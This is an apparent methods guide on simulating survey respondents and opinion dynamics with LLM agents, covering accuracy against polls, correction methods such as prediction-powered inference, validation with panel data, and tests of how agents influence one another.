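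A British study in July 2026 compared a commercial synthetic audience with seven online sampling services and 7,755 human participants. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports that researchers led by the London School of Economics and New York University found its answers close to those of human polling panels. But results from the human services differed by up to 20 percentage points on voting intention, as CMOtech Asia also reports, and differed significantly on all seven substantive questions. Because the human benchmarks vary this much, a synthetic result can be close to some of them and still far from the population's views.

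The study does make a fair point against the sceptics. Many organisations would never pay for a probability survey, so their realistic alternative to a synthetic sample is often an opt-in panel, which also has serious errors. A synthetic sample that performs as well as the panel might be good enough for them, but matching the panel would be a poor basis for claiming that a simulation is accurate.

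### The 2026 Senate elections

Most tests of synthetic respondents use past surveys, so the model may have seen the answers. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offered a way to avoid this problem. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), part of a series on forecasting the midterms, examined whether LLM personas could mimic respondents in pre-election polls. Verasight froze its forecasts five weeks before the vote and later compared them with the results in 14 competitive Senate races.

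For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed breakdown of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each party. The forecasts were right about the winner in nine of the 14 races, compared with ten for polling averages from the same date. The typical error on the margin was 8.3 points for the forecasts and 6.4 points for the polling averages.

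The forecasts were 5.7 points too Republican on average, while the polls were 3.8 points too Republican. It is possible to separate this shared lean from the errors that differed from state to state, because the typical error here is a root-mean-square error:

squared typical error = squared average lean + squared state-to-state error

The state-to-state error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1 points, for the polls. The lean therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the difference in squared error. GPT-6-sol was not much worse than the polls at telling the states apart, but it misjudged the national mood by more. Adjusting the personas to the 2024 result may have contributed to the larger national error, if voters had moved away from the Republicans since then.

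The polls were five weeks old, so the test doesn't show how the synthetic forecasts would compare with polls from the final days. The same national mood affected all 14 races, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated races would. Verasight also used preliminary returns from two days after the election. The company sells surveys of people, so it has a reason to welcome this result, but it made its forecasts before the vote and anyone can compare them with the returns.

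Verasight also compared the divides between groups in its synthetic sample with those in the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of real voters. The correlation between the two sets of divides was 0.79. The model usually got the direction of a divide right but underestimated its size. Its largest errors were for young people, independents who didn't lean towards a party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 personas were also least accurate for independents who didn't lean towards a party, probably because party affiliation provides so much of the information about how someone will vote.

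### Which questions, groups and statistics come out well

The studies use different models, prompts and measures, so they don't support a single accuracy figure for LLMs. Their findings are fairly consistent, though, about where the errors are largest.

| | Usually closer to people | Usually further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Familiar, partisan ones such as presidential approval; some questions on trust and ethical norms | New or less partisan ones; immigration; topics that divide people in ways party doesn't explain |
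| Groups | Strong partisans; people with high education and income | Independents and non-voters; people with low incomes or little education; racial and ethnic minorities |
| Statistics | Overall averages; the order of experimental effects; the direction of partisan divides | Spread of opinion; size of group differences; links between opinions and traits; individual answers |

Some results don't fit the pattern in the table. Pew found large errors for Republicans, even though their party should make their answers easy to predict. The overall averages, usually the most accurate result, were poor in Pew's test and off by 0.4 standard deviations in the World Values Survey comparison. A good average is also weak evidence that the other results are accurate, a point *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) makes in its title.

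Much of the pattern makes sense if LLMs rely on what people have written about a group or a question. Journalists and pollsters have written far more about how Democrats and Republicans view the president than about what an electrician with no party affiliation thinks of a new road charge, so the model has to give a typical answer for the electrician.

The congestion charge has several features associated with large errors. It is local and new, party affiliation may explain only part of what residents think, and the outcome could depend on people with low incomes or no fixed political loyalty. The agents' first answers will probably differ noticeably from the city's survey, so the researcher should keep enough of the budget for human interviews to correct them.

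## Correcting simulated opinions with survey data

When the agents' opinions about the congestion charge differ from the residents', the researcher can change the agents or correct the figures calculated from their answers. Rewording a prompt takes hardly any human data, while training a model on survey answers or measuring its errors can take hundreds of interviews. Correcting the figures is enough if the researcher only wants to estimate the average opinion, but if the agents will debate each other, their own opinions need to match the residents'.

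### Rewording the prompt

If the agents avoid strong opinions, the researcher can tell them to use the whole scale. A small human sample is enough to check whether this helps. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tried it in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, with synthetic consumers who kept answering 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The spread of answers became slightly more realistic, but the consumers got worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

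The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its instructions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an LLM play the participants in a Korean survey about COVID-19. When the model rated 36 claims one at a time instead of all at once, the links between people's traits and their beliefs came much closer to those in the human data. Adding five real participants' answers to the all-at-once prompt improved the distribution of answers but not those links.

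A new prompt adds no information about the city beyond any examples it contains. It may also work for one question and fail for another, since several studies cited in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the prompt and with chance.

### Asking for words instead of numbers

Maier and colleagues had more success when they let the synthetic consumers answer in their own words. An embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then compared each answer with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Each point received a probability according to how similar its statement was to the answer:

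probability of point k ∝ similarity to statement k − lowest of the five similarities

Suppose the electrician agent writes that it would probably vote against the charge, though the buses need the money. The answer's similarity scores with the five statements, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", might be 0.50, 0.56, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.44. Subtracting the lowest score, 0.44, from each leaves 0.06, 0.12, 0.08, 0.02 and 0, which add up to 0.28. Dividing each by 0.28 makes the answer count as 21 percent "strongly oppose", 43 percent "oppose", 29 percent "neither" and 7 percent "support".

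Maier and colleagues, who work for PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, tested this on the 57 consumer surveys mentioned earlier, which covered personal care products and had 9,300 human participants. They measured the similarity of two distributions as 1 minus the largest gap between their running totals. The average similarity was 0.26 when GPT-4o gave a number directly and 0.88 when it used the free-text method. Correlation attainment, which allows for noise in the human ratings, rose from 80 to 90 percent. A conventional statistical model trained on half the surveys reached only 65 percent on the other half.

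A simulation with a similarity of 0.88 can still have serious errors. In the earlier five-answer example about the charge, the largest gap between the running totals was 14 points, so those agents would score 0.86 even though they lacked strong opinions.

A realistic spread also doesn't show that the agents differ from one another in the right way. When Maier and colleagues removed all personal details from the prompts for another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the simulated panels looked like human panels, with a similarity of 0.91, but were much worse at predicting which products people preferred, with correlation attainment falling from 92 to 50 percent. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a similar limit in a study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions, where the free-text method improved the shape of the responses but synthetic consumers were still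 too positive about brands and too much alike.

### Reweighting and rescaling

If the simulation contains too few suburban drivers, the researcher can give each one more weight, as pollsters do with under-represented respondents. Weighting requires only population totals. It corrects the mix of people but not their opinions, so if simulated suburban drivers support the charge more than real ones do, giving them more weight increases the overall error.

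With a survey of the city, the researcher could instead weight the agents by their opinions. In the five-answer example, 15 percent of residents strongly supported the charge but only one agent in 100 did, so that agent would need a weight of 15. With every answer weighted this way, the distribution would match the survey exactly. But agents in a debate influence one another, so the weights can't just be applied at the end. The researcher would have to add 14 copies of the strong supporter before the debate, all with the same job, district and reasons. If no agent had strongly supported the charge, weighting couldn't have added that opinion.

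Another correction rescales the simulated answers so that they vary as much as people's. Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, in *AI as Respondent*, compared five models with survey participants in China and the United States who rated descriptions of families. The variance of the models' ratings was between 1.1 and 2.1, against 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and the models missed differences between men and women. *AI as Respondent* proposes restoring the variance within each subgroup, which requires enough human answers from each subgroup to measure its variance. Rescaling keeps the agents in the same order, so an agent on the wrong side of the average moves further in the wrong direction.

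### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on human data. The model receives a respondent's profile and a question, and training adjusts its parameters to make that respondent's real answer more probable. Some researchers instead train it to match the distribution of answers within a group.

Training a model on human answers changes the agents themselves, and can improve averages, spread and the links between traits and opinions together. It can also improve predictions for experiments the model has not seen. Choi and colleagues cite a project that trained two open models on about 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 participants in social science studies. On new experiments, the models' prediction errors were 30 and 26 percent lower than GPT-4o's. Few researchers have that much data, but the method in *Distribution Shift Alignment*, which trains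 a model on how answers differ between groups, reduced the amount of human data needed by 53 to 69 percent.

The benefit of training a model on survey data depends on how closely the data resemble the new question. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel. When asked what Americans had eaten the previous day, these models misestimated average calorie intake by 181 percent, compared with 88 percent for models given only a demographic prompt. For the congestion charge, a few hundred answers about local transport could therefore be more useful than thousands about national politics.

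### Rectifying the estimate

Rectification corrects the estimate calculated from the agents' answers without changing the agents. Suppose an LLM gives each of 10,000 personas a probability of supporting the charge, and the average is 0.62. The researcher also interviews 500 randomly selected residents and has the LLM predict each resident's answer from the same kind of persona. With support counted as 1 and any other answer as 0, the residents' answers average 0.51, while the LLM's predictions for them average 0.60.

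The method rests on a simple identity. Across the whole population,

average human answer = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

This is true however bad the simulated answers are. The researcher estimates the first term on the right from the 10,000 personas and the second from the 500 pairs:

corrected estimate = 0.62 + (0.51 − 0.60) = 0.53

Machine learning researchers introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s.

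The residents' own average, 0.51, was already an unbiased estimate, so the simulated answers are worth adding only if they make it more precise. Suppose the variance is 0.25 for the human answers and 0.04 for the simulated ones, and the correlation r between them is 0.5. Then

variance of the differences = 0.25 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.5 × √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.19

variance of the corrected estimate = 0.04/10,000 + 0.19/500 = 0.000384

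With the 500 residents' answers alone, the variance of the average is 0.25/500 = 0.0005. Adding the 10,000 simulated answers lowers the variance to 0.000384 and the margin of error from 4.4 to 3.8 points. Reaching that variance with interviews alone would take 0.25/0.000384, or about 650 people, so the simulated answers improve precision as much as about 150 more interviews would.

This works only because the LLM outputs probabilities. If each agent instead gave a definite yes or no, drawn at random according to its probability, the average would stay about the same, but the simulated variance would rise to 0.24 and the correlation would fall to about 0.2. The corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from 310 interviews, fewer than the 500 actually carried out. The researcher should therefore use the agents' probabilities for the correction, even if the debate uses definite answers.

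### How much simulated answers can add

A safer version of the formula gives the simulated answers an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (average of all simulated answers − average of the paired simulated answers)

If λ is 1, this is the same formula as before. If λ is 0, it ignores the simulation. With n pairs and a very large number of personas, the variance of the estimate is

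(human variance − 2λ × covariance + λ² × simulated variance)/n

The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance divided by the simulated variance. Substituting that value gives

human variance × (1 − r²)/n

Adding simulated answers can make n human answers worth at most n/(1 − r²), where r² is the share of the variation between people that the simulated answers account for. Only interviews can provide information about the rest. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain that this limit comes from the data and not from the formula. If the average human answer rises in a straight line with the simulated one, no other unbiased method can do better in large samples.

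| Correlation r | Largest gain | 500 human answers are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 521 |
| 0.37 | 16% | 579 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 667 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 980 |
| 0.9 | 426% | 2,632 |

The correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues measured for digital twins would therefore make 500 interviews as informative as about 520, no matter how many twins the researcher ran. The gain disappears with very few interviews, because the researcher has to estimate λ from them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the correction helps only if r is greater than 1/√(n − 2). At r = 0.2, the researcher would have to interview more than 27 people.

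Measured gains in precision have been small. Krsteski and colleagues corrected estimates for three survey questions with 100 human answers each. Before the correction, the four simulation methods missed the true averages by between 35 and 86 percent, averaged over the questions. With a tuned λ, the errors fell to between 3 and 5 percent, but λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates depended mostly on the human answers. The average gain in effective sample size was between 1 and 7 percent, and the best single result was 14 percent. With λ fixed at 1, the corrected estimates were less precise than the human answers alone.

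Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, did about as well with much more data. They added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. The gain was small partly because people's answers are hard for any model to predict. In a reply to a reader of *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman says that people agree more about how to label a text than about how to answer a survey. The large savings from using LLMs to label texts are therefore a poor guide to the savings in opinion research.

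### What the correction assumes

Above all, the people in the pairs must be a random sample of the target population, or the researcher must know how to weight them to represent it. If the 500 residents came from an opt-in panel that is unusually friendly to the council, rectification would estimate the panel's opinion, not the city's. Adding more personas would narrow the margin of error but not remove this bias. The average of the human answers would be biased in the same way.

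The 10,000 personas must represent that population too. In the example, the simulated answers average 0.62 for the personas but 0.60 for the interviewed residents. If both groups represent the city, a gap that large should occur by chance only about three times in 100. The researcher should check whether one group has too many people from the centre, for example. Mozer recommends this kind of comparison. Survey statisticians have standard methods for reweighting the pairs.

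The model, prompt and personal details must also be the same for both groups. Mozer warns that if a company updates its LLM between the two sets of predictions, the error measured on one version may not apply to the other.

Finally, a correction for the whole city may be wrong for its parts. In the earlier example, the agents' support was 10 points too low in the suburbs, where 60 percent of residents live, and 15 points too high in the centre. The citywide correction would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0 points, so both errors would remain. More interviews would help only if the researcher corrected each area separately, which leaves fewer pairs for each correction. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error shrank in six of seven subgroups but grew from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

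In an experiment, if a leaflet changes how wrong the agents are, the researcher has to correct the groups with and without the leaflet separately. *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides free software that calculates corrected treatment effects and helps divide a budget between human and simulated answers. Chen and colleagues show that for a panel interviewed in January and June, the gain from using simulated answers depends on the correlation between real and simulated *changes* in opinion. That correlation can be low even if the model predicts each month's opinions well.

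### Three methods and 74 people

Choi and colleagues compared prompting, rectification and fine-tuning on the same small sample. In a May 2020 survey, 1,466 South Koreans rated 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 from 1 ("not accurate at all") to 4 ("very accurate"). The researchers used 74 participants as a pilot sample and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392.

They scored each participant's "discernment", the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. They then checked whether the simulation reproduced the distribution of discernment, the differences between individuals, and the links between discernment and 12 traits.

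| | Links with traits (1 is perfect) | Distance between distributions (0 is perfect) | Correlation for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, model writes the answer | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
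| Fine-tuned, added layer chooses the answer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Two versions of Qwen3-8B were fine-tuned on the same pilot answers. The version with an extra layer that assigned a probability to each option gave the best result. The other, which wrote its answer as text, gave one of the worst results and did worse on all three measures than a prompt that handled one claim at a time and used no human answers.

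The best version's lead over that prompt is less certain than it looks in the table. Only its advantage in the distribution was clearly larger than sampling error, and Choi and colleagues trained it only once, on a single pilot sample. This version was also much less accurate for some groups. Among conservatives, its score for links with traits was 0.40, although the 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.65. If the pilot had the same political mix as the rest of the survey, it included only about 11 conservatives.

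Rectification isn't in the table because it corrects averages and doesn't predict individual ratings. The true average rating was 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones. Rectification improved the simplest prompt's averages from 1.77 and 3.45 to 2.12 and 3.08. But it made the most accurate prompt's averages slightly worse, moving them from 2.02 and 3.13 to 2.11 and 3.07. After rectification, the averages from all four prompting methods were within 0.02 of each other. This suggests that the tuned formula gave the simulated answers very little weight and mostly reproduced the average of the 74 people, including its sampling error.

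Rectification hardly worked with the fine-tuned models. The version that wrote its answers rated false claims at 1.57 on average, and rectification changed this only to 1.58. The researchers had trained it on the same 74 people whose answers they used to measure its errors. If a model memorises those answers, its measured error is zero, so rectification subtracts nothing, even if the model is wrong about everyone else.

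### Keeping some human answers back

This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model fits the random error in a sample as well as the real pattern. Rewording a prompt can also cause overfitting. Suppose 45 percent of residents support the charge, but a survey of 100 people finds 50 percent. A researcher who keeps changing the prompt until the agents also reach 50 percent will report a perfect match, though the agents are five points above the true figure. Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements by hand to fit the same 57 surveys on which they reported results, so the 90 percent figure may be too optimistic for new surveys.

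To avoid this, the researcher should divide the human data into three parts before starting:

- calibration data, for fitting weights, choosing examples for the prompt or fine-tuning the model;
- tuning data, for comparing the resulting versions and picking one;
- test data, for measuring the chosen version's error once, at the end.

The researcher should split the data into three parts by person, so that nobody's answers appear in more than one part. If the simulation has to predict answers to new questions, the test part also needs questions that don't appear in the other two.

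The pairs used for rectification also have to be separate from the fine-tuning data. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between the two purposes, and the error was smallest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to rectification. That ratio comes from a single question and may not suit others, but it is a reason not to use every interview for training.

When there are too few interviews to split permanently between training the model and measuring its error, cross-fitting lets the researcher use each one for both. With 500 people in five groups of 100, the researcher trains the model on four groups and predicts the answers of the fifth, then repeats this for each of the other groups. Each person's error then comes from a model that never saw that person's answers. This requires training five models, and Song and colleagues warn against adjusting other settings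 on the full dataset, because that lets information leak between the groups.

The final test should require positive evidence that the error is small. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends an equivalence test, with the acceptable error fixed in advance. Suppose the limit is five points, and support among the agents differs by two points from support among the 300 residents in the test data. The 90 percent interval for the error runs from about −3 to 7 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the simulation fails the equivalence test because the true error could easily exceed five points.

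### Exploration and confirmation

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) divide these methods into two kinds. Heuristic methods, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, are meant to make simulated answers similar enough to human ones to replace them. Statistical calibration, which includes rectification, assumes that the simulated answers are wrong and uses human data to account for the error. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic methods for exploring ideas but want statistical calibration for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis and reports how uncertain the result is.

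Their main reason is that high average accuracy can hide errors that distort comparisons between groups. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which an LLM's labels were 90 percent accurate, but a regression using them was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. To rule out such errors, a researcher would have to know how people answer, and would then have little need for the simulation.

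Fine-tuning can still be useful in confirmatory work, because predictions that correlate more strongly with human answers make rectification more precise. But improvement on old questions doesn't guarantee improvement on a new one. A large enough test on the new question could provide good evidence, but it would require collecting the human answers that rectification needs anyway.

Exploration has risks too. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which LLMs reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human studies had found none. A researcher who used such a model to choose hypotheses would waste many interviews on effects that don't exist.

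Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's errors would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. For a typical opinion survey, the answer is probably yes, because adding the model's answers has produced gains of at most about 14 percent so far. This could change if models become much better at predicting individual answers, or if interviews are so expensive that saving even a tenth of them matters.

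### Corrected estimates, uncorrected agents

A more basic limit for simulated debates is that rectification corrects the estimate but leaves the agents' answers unchanged. In the example, it lowers estimated support from 0.62 to 0.53, but the agents' answers still average 0.62, so a debate among them would start with too many supporters. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that the responses remain biased. They recommend fine-tuning on all the available human answers when a good simulator matters more than a good estimate, although some answers still have to be set aside for testing.

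The researcher could use the 500 pairs to adjust the agents' starting opinions. Hullman and colleagues describe one method, which fits a model that predicts the LLM's error from people's traits and subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. If the LLM overestimates support by 15 points in the centre and underestimates it by 10 in the suburbs, the correction makes central agents less likely to start as supporters and suburban agents more likely. But the same LLM still generates the agents' posts and reactions, so its bias may return as the debate goes on.

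Correcting the result after the debate is no safer. Suppose support among the agents rises from 62 to 70 percent during the debate. Subtracting the nine-point error measured at the start gives 61 percent, but this assumes that the discussion left the error unchanged. If the agents give in to one another more easily than people do, part of the increase is new error that the interviews with the 500 residents couldn't capture. To measure it, the researcher needs data from people who have discussed the charge.

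## Testing whether agents influence one another as people do

Suppose the researcher has corrected the agents so that the simulated city matches the January survey on support for the congestion charge, the spread of opinion and the differences between districts. The researcher still has to find out whether the agents change one another's minds as residents do, which a single survey can't show.

### Two rules, one starting survey

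Let opinions run from 0 (completely against the charge) to 1 (completely in favour). Under the rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including its own:

next opinion of agent i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × current opinion of agent j

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's rule, from 1990, also ties each agent to its first opinion:

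next opinion of agent i = γ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × current opinion of agent j + (1 − γ) × first opinion of agent i

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how open the agent is to influence. At γ = 1, the formula becomes DeGroot's.

Suppose two residents start at 0.2 and 0.8 and give equal weight to themselves and each other. Under DeGroot's rule, both move to 0.5 and stay there. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with γ = 0.5, the resident who started at 0.2 moves to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the other moves to 0.65. Their average is still 0.5, so every later round produces the same two values and the residents never agree.

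Both rules fit a survey taken before the discussion equally well. They also fit a later survey equally well if it reports only the average, which is 0.5 throughout. To tell the rules apart, the researcher has to measure the spread of opinion again after the discussion.

### What a panel adds to two surveys

Many pollsters draw a new sample for each survey. Suppose they find 50 percent support in January and 60 percent in June. At least two very different histories, shown here per 100 residents, fit those figures:

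| | Few people switch | More people switch |
|---|---|---|
| Support the charge both times | 50 | 45 |
| Switch to supporting it | 10 | 15 |
| Switch away from supporting it | 0 | 5 |
| Don't support it either time | 40 | 35 |
| Support in January | 50 | 50 |
| Support in June | 60 | 60 |

A simulation in which supporters never change sides could match both surveys even if one in ten real supporters did. A panel survey questions the same people each time, so it fills in the first four rows and shows whether supporters changed sides.

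A panel also measures the overall change more precisely. With two separate random samples of 1,000 people each, the ten-point rise has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. With a panel of 1,000, the margin is 1.9 points if 10 percent switched answers and 2.7 if 20 percent did, because people who gave the same answer twice add little uncertainty.

Some apparent switching is just inconsistency. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, gave answers on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint 8.1 percent of the time. Standard personas run on a Qwen model did so 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time, although nothing had happened to them between answers. The paper's own persona design lowered the rate to 7.4 percent.

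If 8 of the 100 residents in the table answered inconsistently, four in each direction, that would account for four of the five who seem to have turned against the charge. A third interview would help show who really changed their mind, because those people should mostly repeat their new answer. For the agents, the researcher can ask the survey question twice with no discussion in between and compare how many switch with how many switch after a discussion.

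### Influence, or the same news?

A panel can show that the electrician and his neighbour both turned against the charge in March, but not that one persuaded the other. Both may have seen the same report about the cameras, or both may drive to work and have reacted separately to a rise in parking fees. Friends tend to resemble each other, so their opinions often change together even when neither influences the other.

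The best way to find out is an experiment. The council could randomly invite half of a panel to discussion groups. If support rises by 10 points among those invited and by 7 among the rest, the invitation added 3 points, and the other 7 came from whatever reached everyone. If the participants also persuade people in the other half, the true effect of discussion is larger. The simulation needs the same comparison, between runs with the agents' feeds switched on and runs with the same news but the feeds switched off. If support rises by 10 points in both, the simulation matches the total rise among those invited without reproducing the effect of discussion.

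Without an experiment, the researcher needs to know who was in contact with whom before opinions changed. The researcher can then check whether people moved towards views that their contacts already held. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, since people choose their contacts.

The order of events in a simulation can also show that an explanation is false. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added behavioural instructions to agents' profiles and compared each run with a matched run that lacked the instruction. In a simulation of cooperation spreading from person to person, some instructions changed how much agents contributed in the first period, before any agent had observed its partners, so contagion could not have caused that change. In another simulation, some instructions led to more discussion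 without making group opinions more extreme.

### Predicting the next wave

With a panel, the researcher can test the whole simulation against a future that it has not seen:

1. Use the January wave to set the agents' personas and starting opinions.
2. Freeze the model version, the prompts, the network, the news the agents will receive and the number of rounds.
3. Run the simulation many times and record the forecast before looking at the June answers.
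4. Ask the agents the June questionnaire and compare their answers with those of the same residents.
5. Make the same forecast with simpler methods.

Researchers usually give too little thought to the number of rounds. Thirty rounds might represent a month or half a year. If a researcher sees the June survey result and stops the simulation at round 12 because the curve happens to match it there, they have used the survey to calibrate the model and can't also use it as a test.

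News that arrives after a simulation is frozen also causes problems. If the council halves the charge in April, a simulation frozen in January won't account for it. The researcher can add the announcement afterwards, but must then describe the result as a forecast that assumes knowledge of the news, and give the same information to any competing methods that can use it.

Suppose support was 42 percent in August and 45 percent in January, and turns out to be 49 percent in June:

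| Forecast for June | Predicted support | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change since January | 45 | 4 points |
| Same trend as from August to January | 48 | 1 point |
| Friedkin–Johnsen model | 47 | 2 points |
| LLM simulation, average of 30 runs | 57 | 8 points |

The June survey has its own margin of error, so it can't show whether the trend or the Friedkin–Johnsen model did better. But the LLM simulation did worse than a forecast of no change, which is hard to beat over a few months because most opinions move slowly. If the rule-based Friedkin–Johnsen model performs as well as the LLM simulation, the agents' conversations, however realistic, have added nothing to the forecast.

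Even a panel of 1,000 people provides only one outcome for total support, because they all live through the same five months. A forecast of that one outcome can be right by luck, so the researcher should repeat the comparison for several questions and check how many people switched, in which direction and in which groups.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model also needs a value for γ, which the researcher has to get from earlier waves or from an experiment. If the researcher uses the June wave to adjust γ, the model must be tested on a later wave.

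Published examples of this full procedure with interacting LLM agents are hard to find. The nearest is probably *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), which uses a panel that has followed Americans since 1986. The model predicts a respondent's answer in 2019 from their answers in five waves between 1986 and 2011. This tests the model on a later wave, but it simulates each respondent alone, so it can't show whether agents influence one another realistically. The paper calls longitudinal simulation unsolved and describes LLMs as weak models of events that depend on one another over time.

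The gap is partly due to a lack of data. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) identifies the scarcity of longitudinal data as a key obstacle for theories of opinion change in general. Few panels record who talks to whom. Researchers have mostly tested parts of the process instead.

### How far one agent moves another

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) measured influence between agents directly. Yang showed an agent a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied that number while holding everything else fixed, and recorded the agent's new opinion. The "coupling gain" is the slope of a line through the agent's new opinions plotted against the neighbour's. An agent that ignores its neighbour has a gain of 0, and one that copies it completely has a gain of 1.

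The gain varied widely between models but hardly changed when Yang reworded the prompt. It was also about the same when the number came from an impersonal source instead of a neighbour. The agents were therefore reacting to the number as evidence, with little sign that it mattered who held the opinion.

Yang then put six agents at a time into written discussions. The gain from a single neighbour turned out to be a poor guide to what happened:

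| Model | Pull of one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's written views | Spread of opinion after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek's agents yielded most to a single neighbour's rating but stayed divided in a group, while Claude's yielded least to the rating but almost reached consensus. Across 16 models, agents that were more strongly influenced by a group's written views tended to end with a smaller spread of opinion (correlation −0.70). Researchers should therefore measure influence in the format that the simulation uses. If the agents read five posts in a feed, a test with one neighbour's rating may rank the models in reverse order.

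The agents that changed their opinions also followed DeGroot's rule more closely than Friedkin and Johnsen's. Each new opinion depended heavily on the agent's previous opinion and hardly at all on its first. In the earlier two-person example, such agents would both end at 0.5. If real residents stay attached to their first opinions, a simulation like this will produce too much agreement, and running more rounds will increase the error.

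### Consensus that the model brings with it

Even when agents converge, they may be converging on the model's opinion and not on a compromise. Yang's test for this starts the same discussion several times from different average opinions. If the agents are averaging one another's views, the final average should rise one for one with the starting average. If the model pulls everyone towards a fixed opinion p, then

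final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

where κ is the strength of the pull. Suppose a debate about the charge ends at 56 when it starts at 30, and at 64 when it starts at 70. A difference of 40 points at the start has shrunk to 8, so 1 − κ is 8/40 = 0.2 and κ is 0.8. Solving for p gives 62.5. The researcher could report that discussion makes sceptical residents warm to the charge, but the agents would drift towards 62.5 almost regardless of what the residents thought.

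On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, agents from four models averaged one another's opinions fairly faithfully, and the group's final average was usually within a point or so of its starting one. On whether the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points lower than they began, DeepSeek agents ended 18 points lower, and Gemini agents did not shift. To check that these shifts weren't caused by the answer lying at the end of the scale, Yang used questions with answers near the middle. When asked what percentage of the Earth is covered by water, groups of Qwen agents moved to about 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90.

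*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found evidence of a similar pull using a different method. It fitted DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models to the opinions of LLM agents, then used the fitted models to predict held-out runs. A term for the LLM's own bias was critical for accurate predictions, including in a test with 60 Llama 3.1 agents discussing vaccines.

The path to the final opinion can also differ. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), LLM agents and the Friedkin–Johnsen model often produced comparable changes across the whole population, but the agents' opinions changed abruptly where the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted gradual movement. On nuclear energy, for example, two political coalitions moved towards neutrality under both methods, but more abruptly with LLM agents. This difference matters when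 simulating a campaign week by week.

None of these three comparisons includes people, so they offer limited evidence about whether agents influence one another as people do. Agreement with the Friedkin–Johnsen model shows only that the agents match another model. A pull towards the truth may be realistic, since someone in a real discussion about how much of the Earth is water may know the answer. Yang also found that none of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour on its own, so groups polarised only when the prompt told agents to favour their existing views. That is a fault only if residents behave differently.

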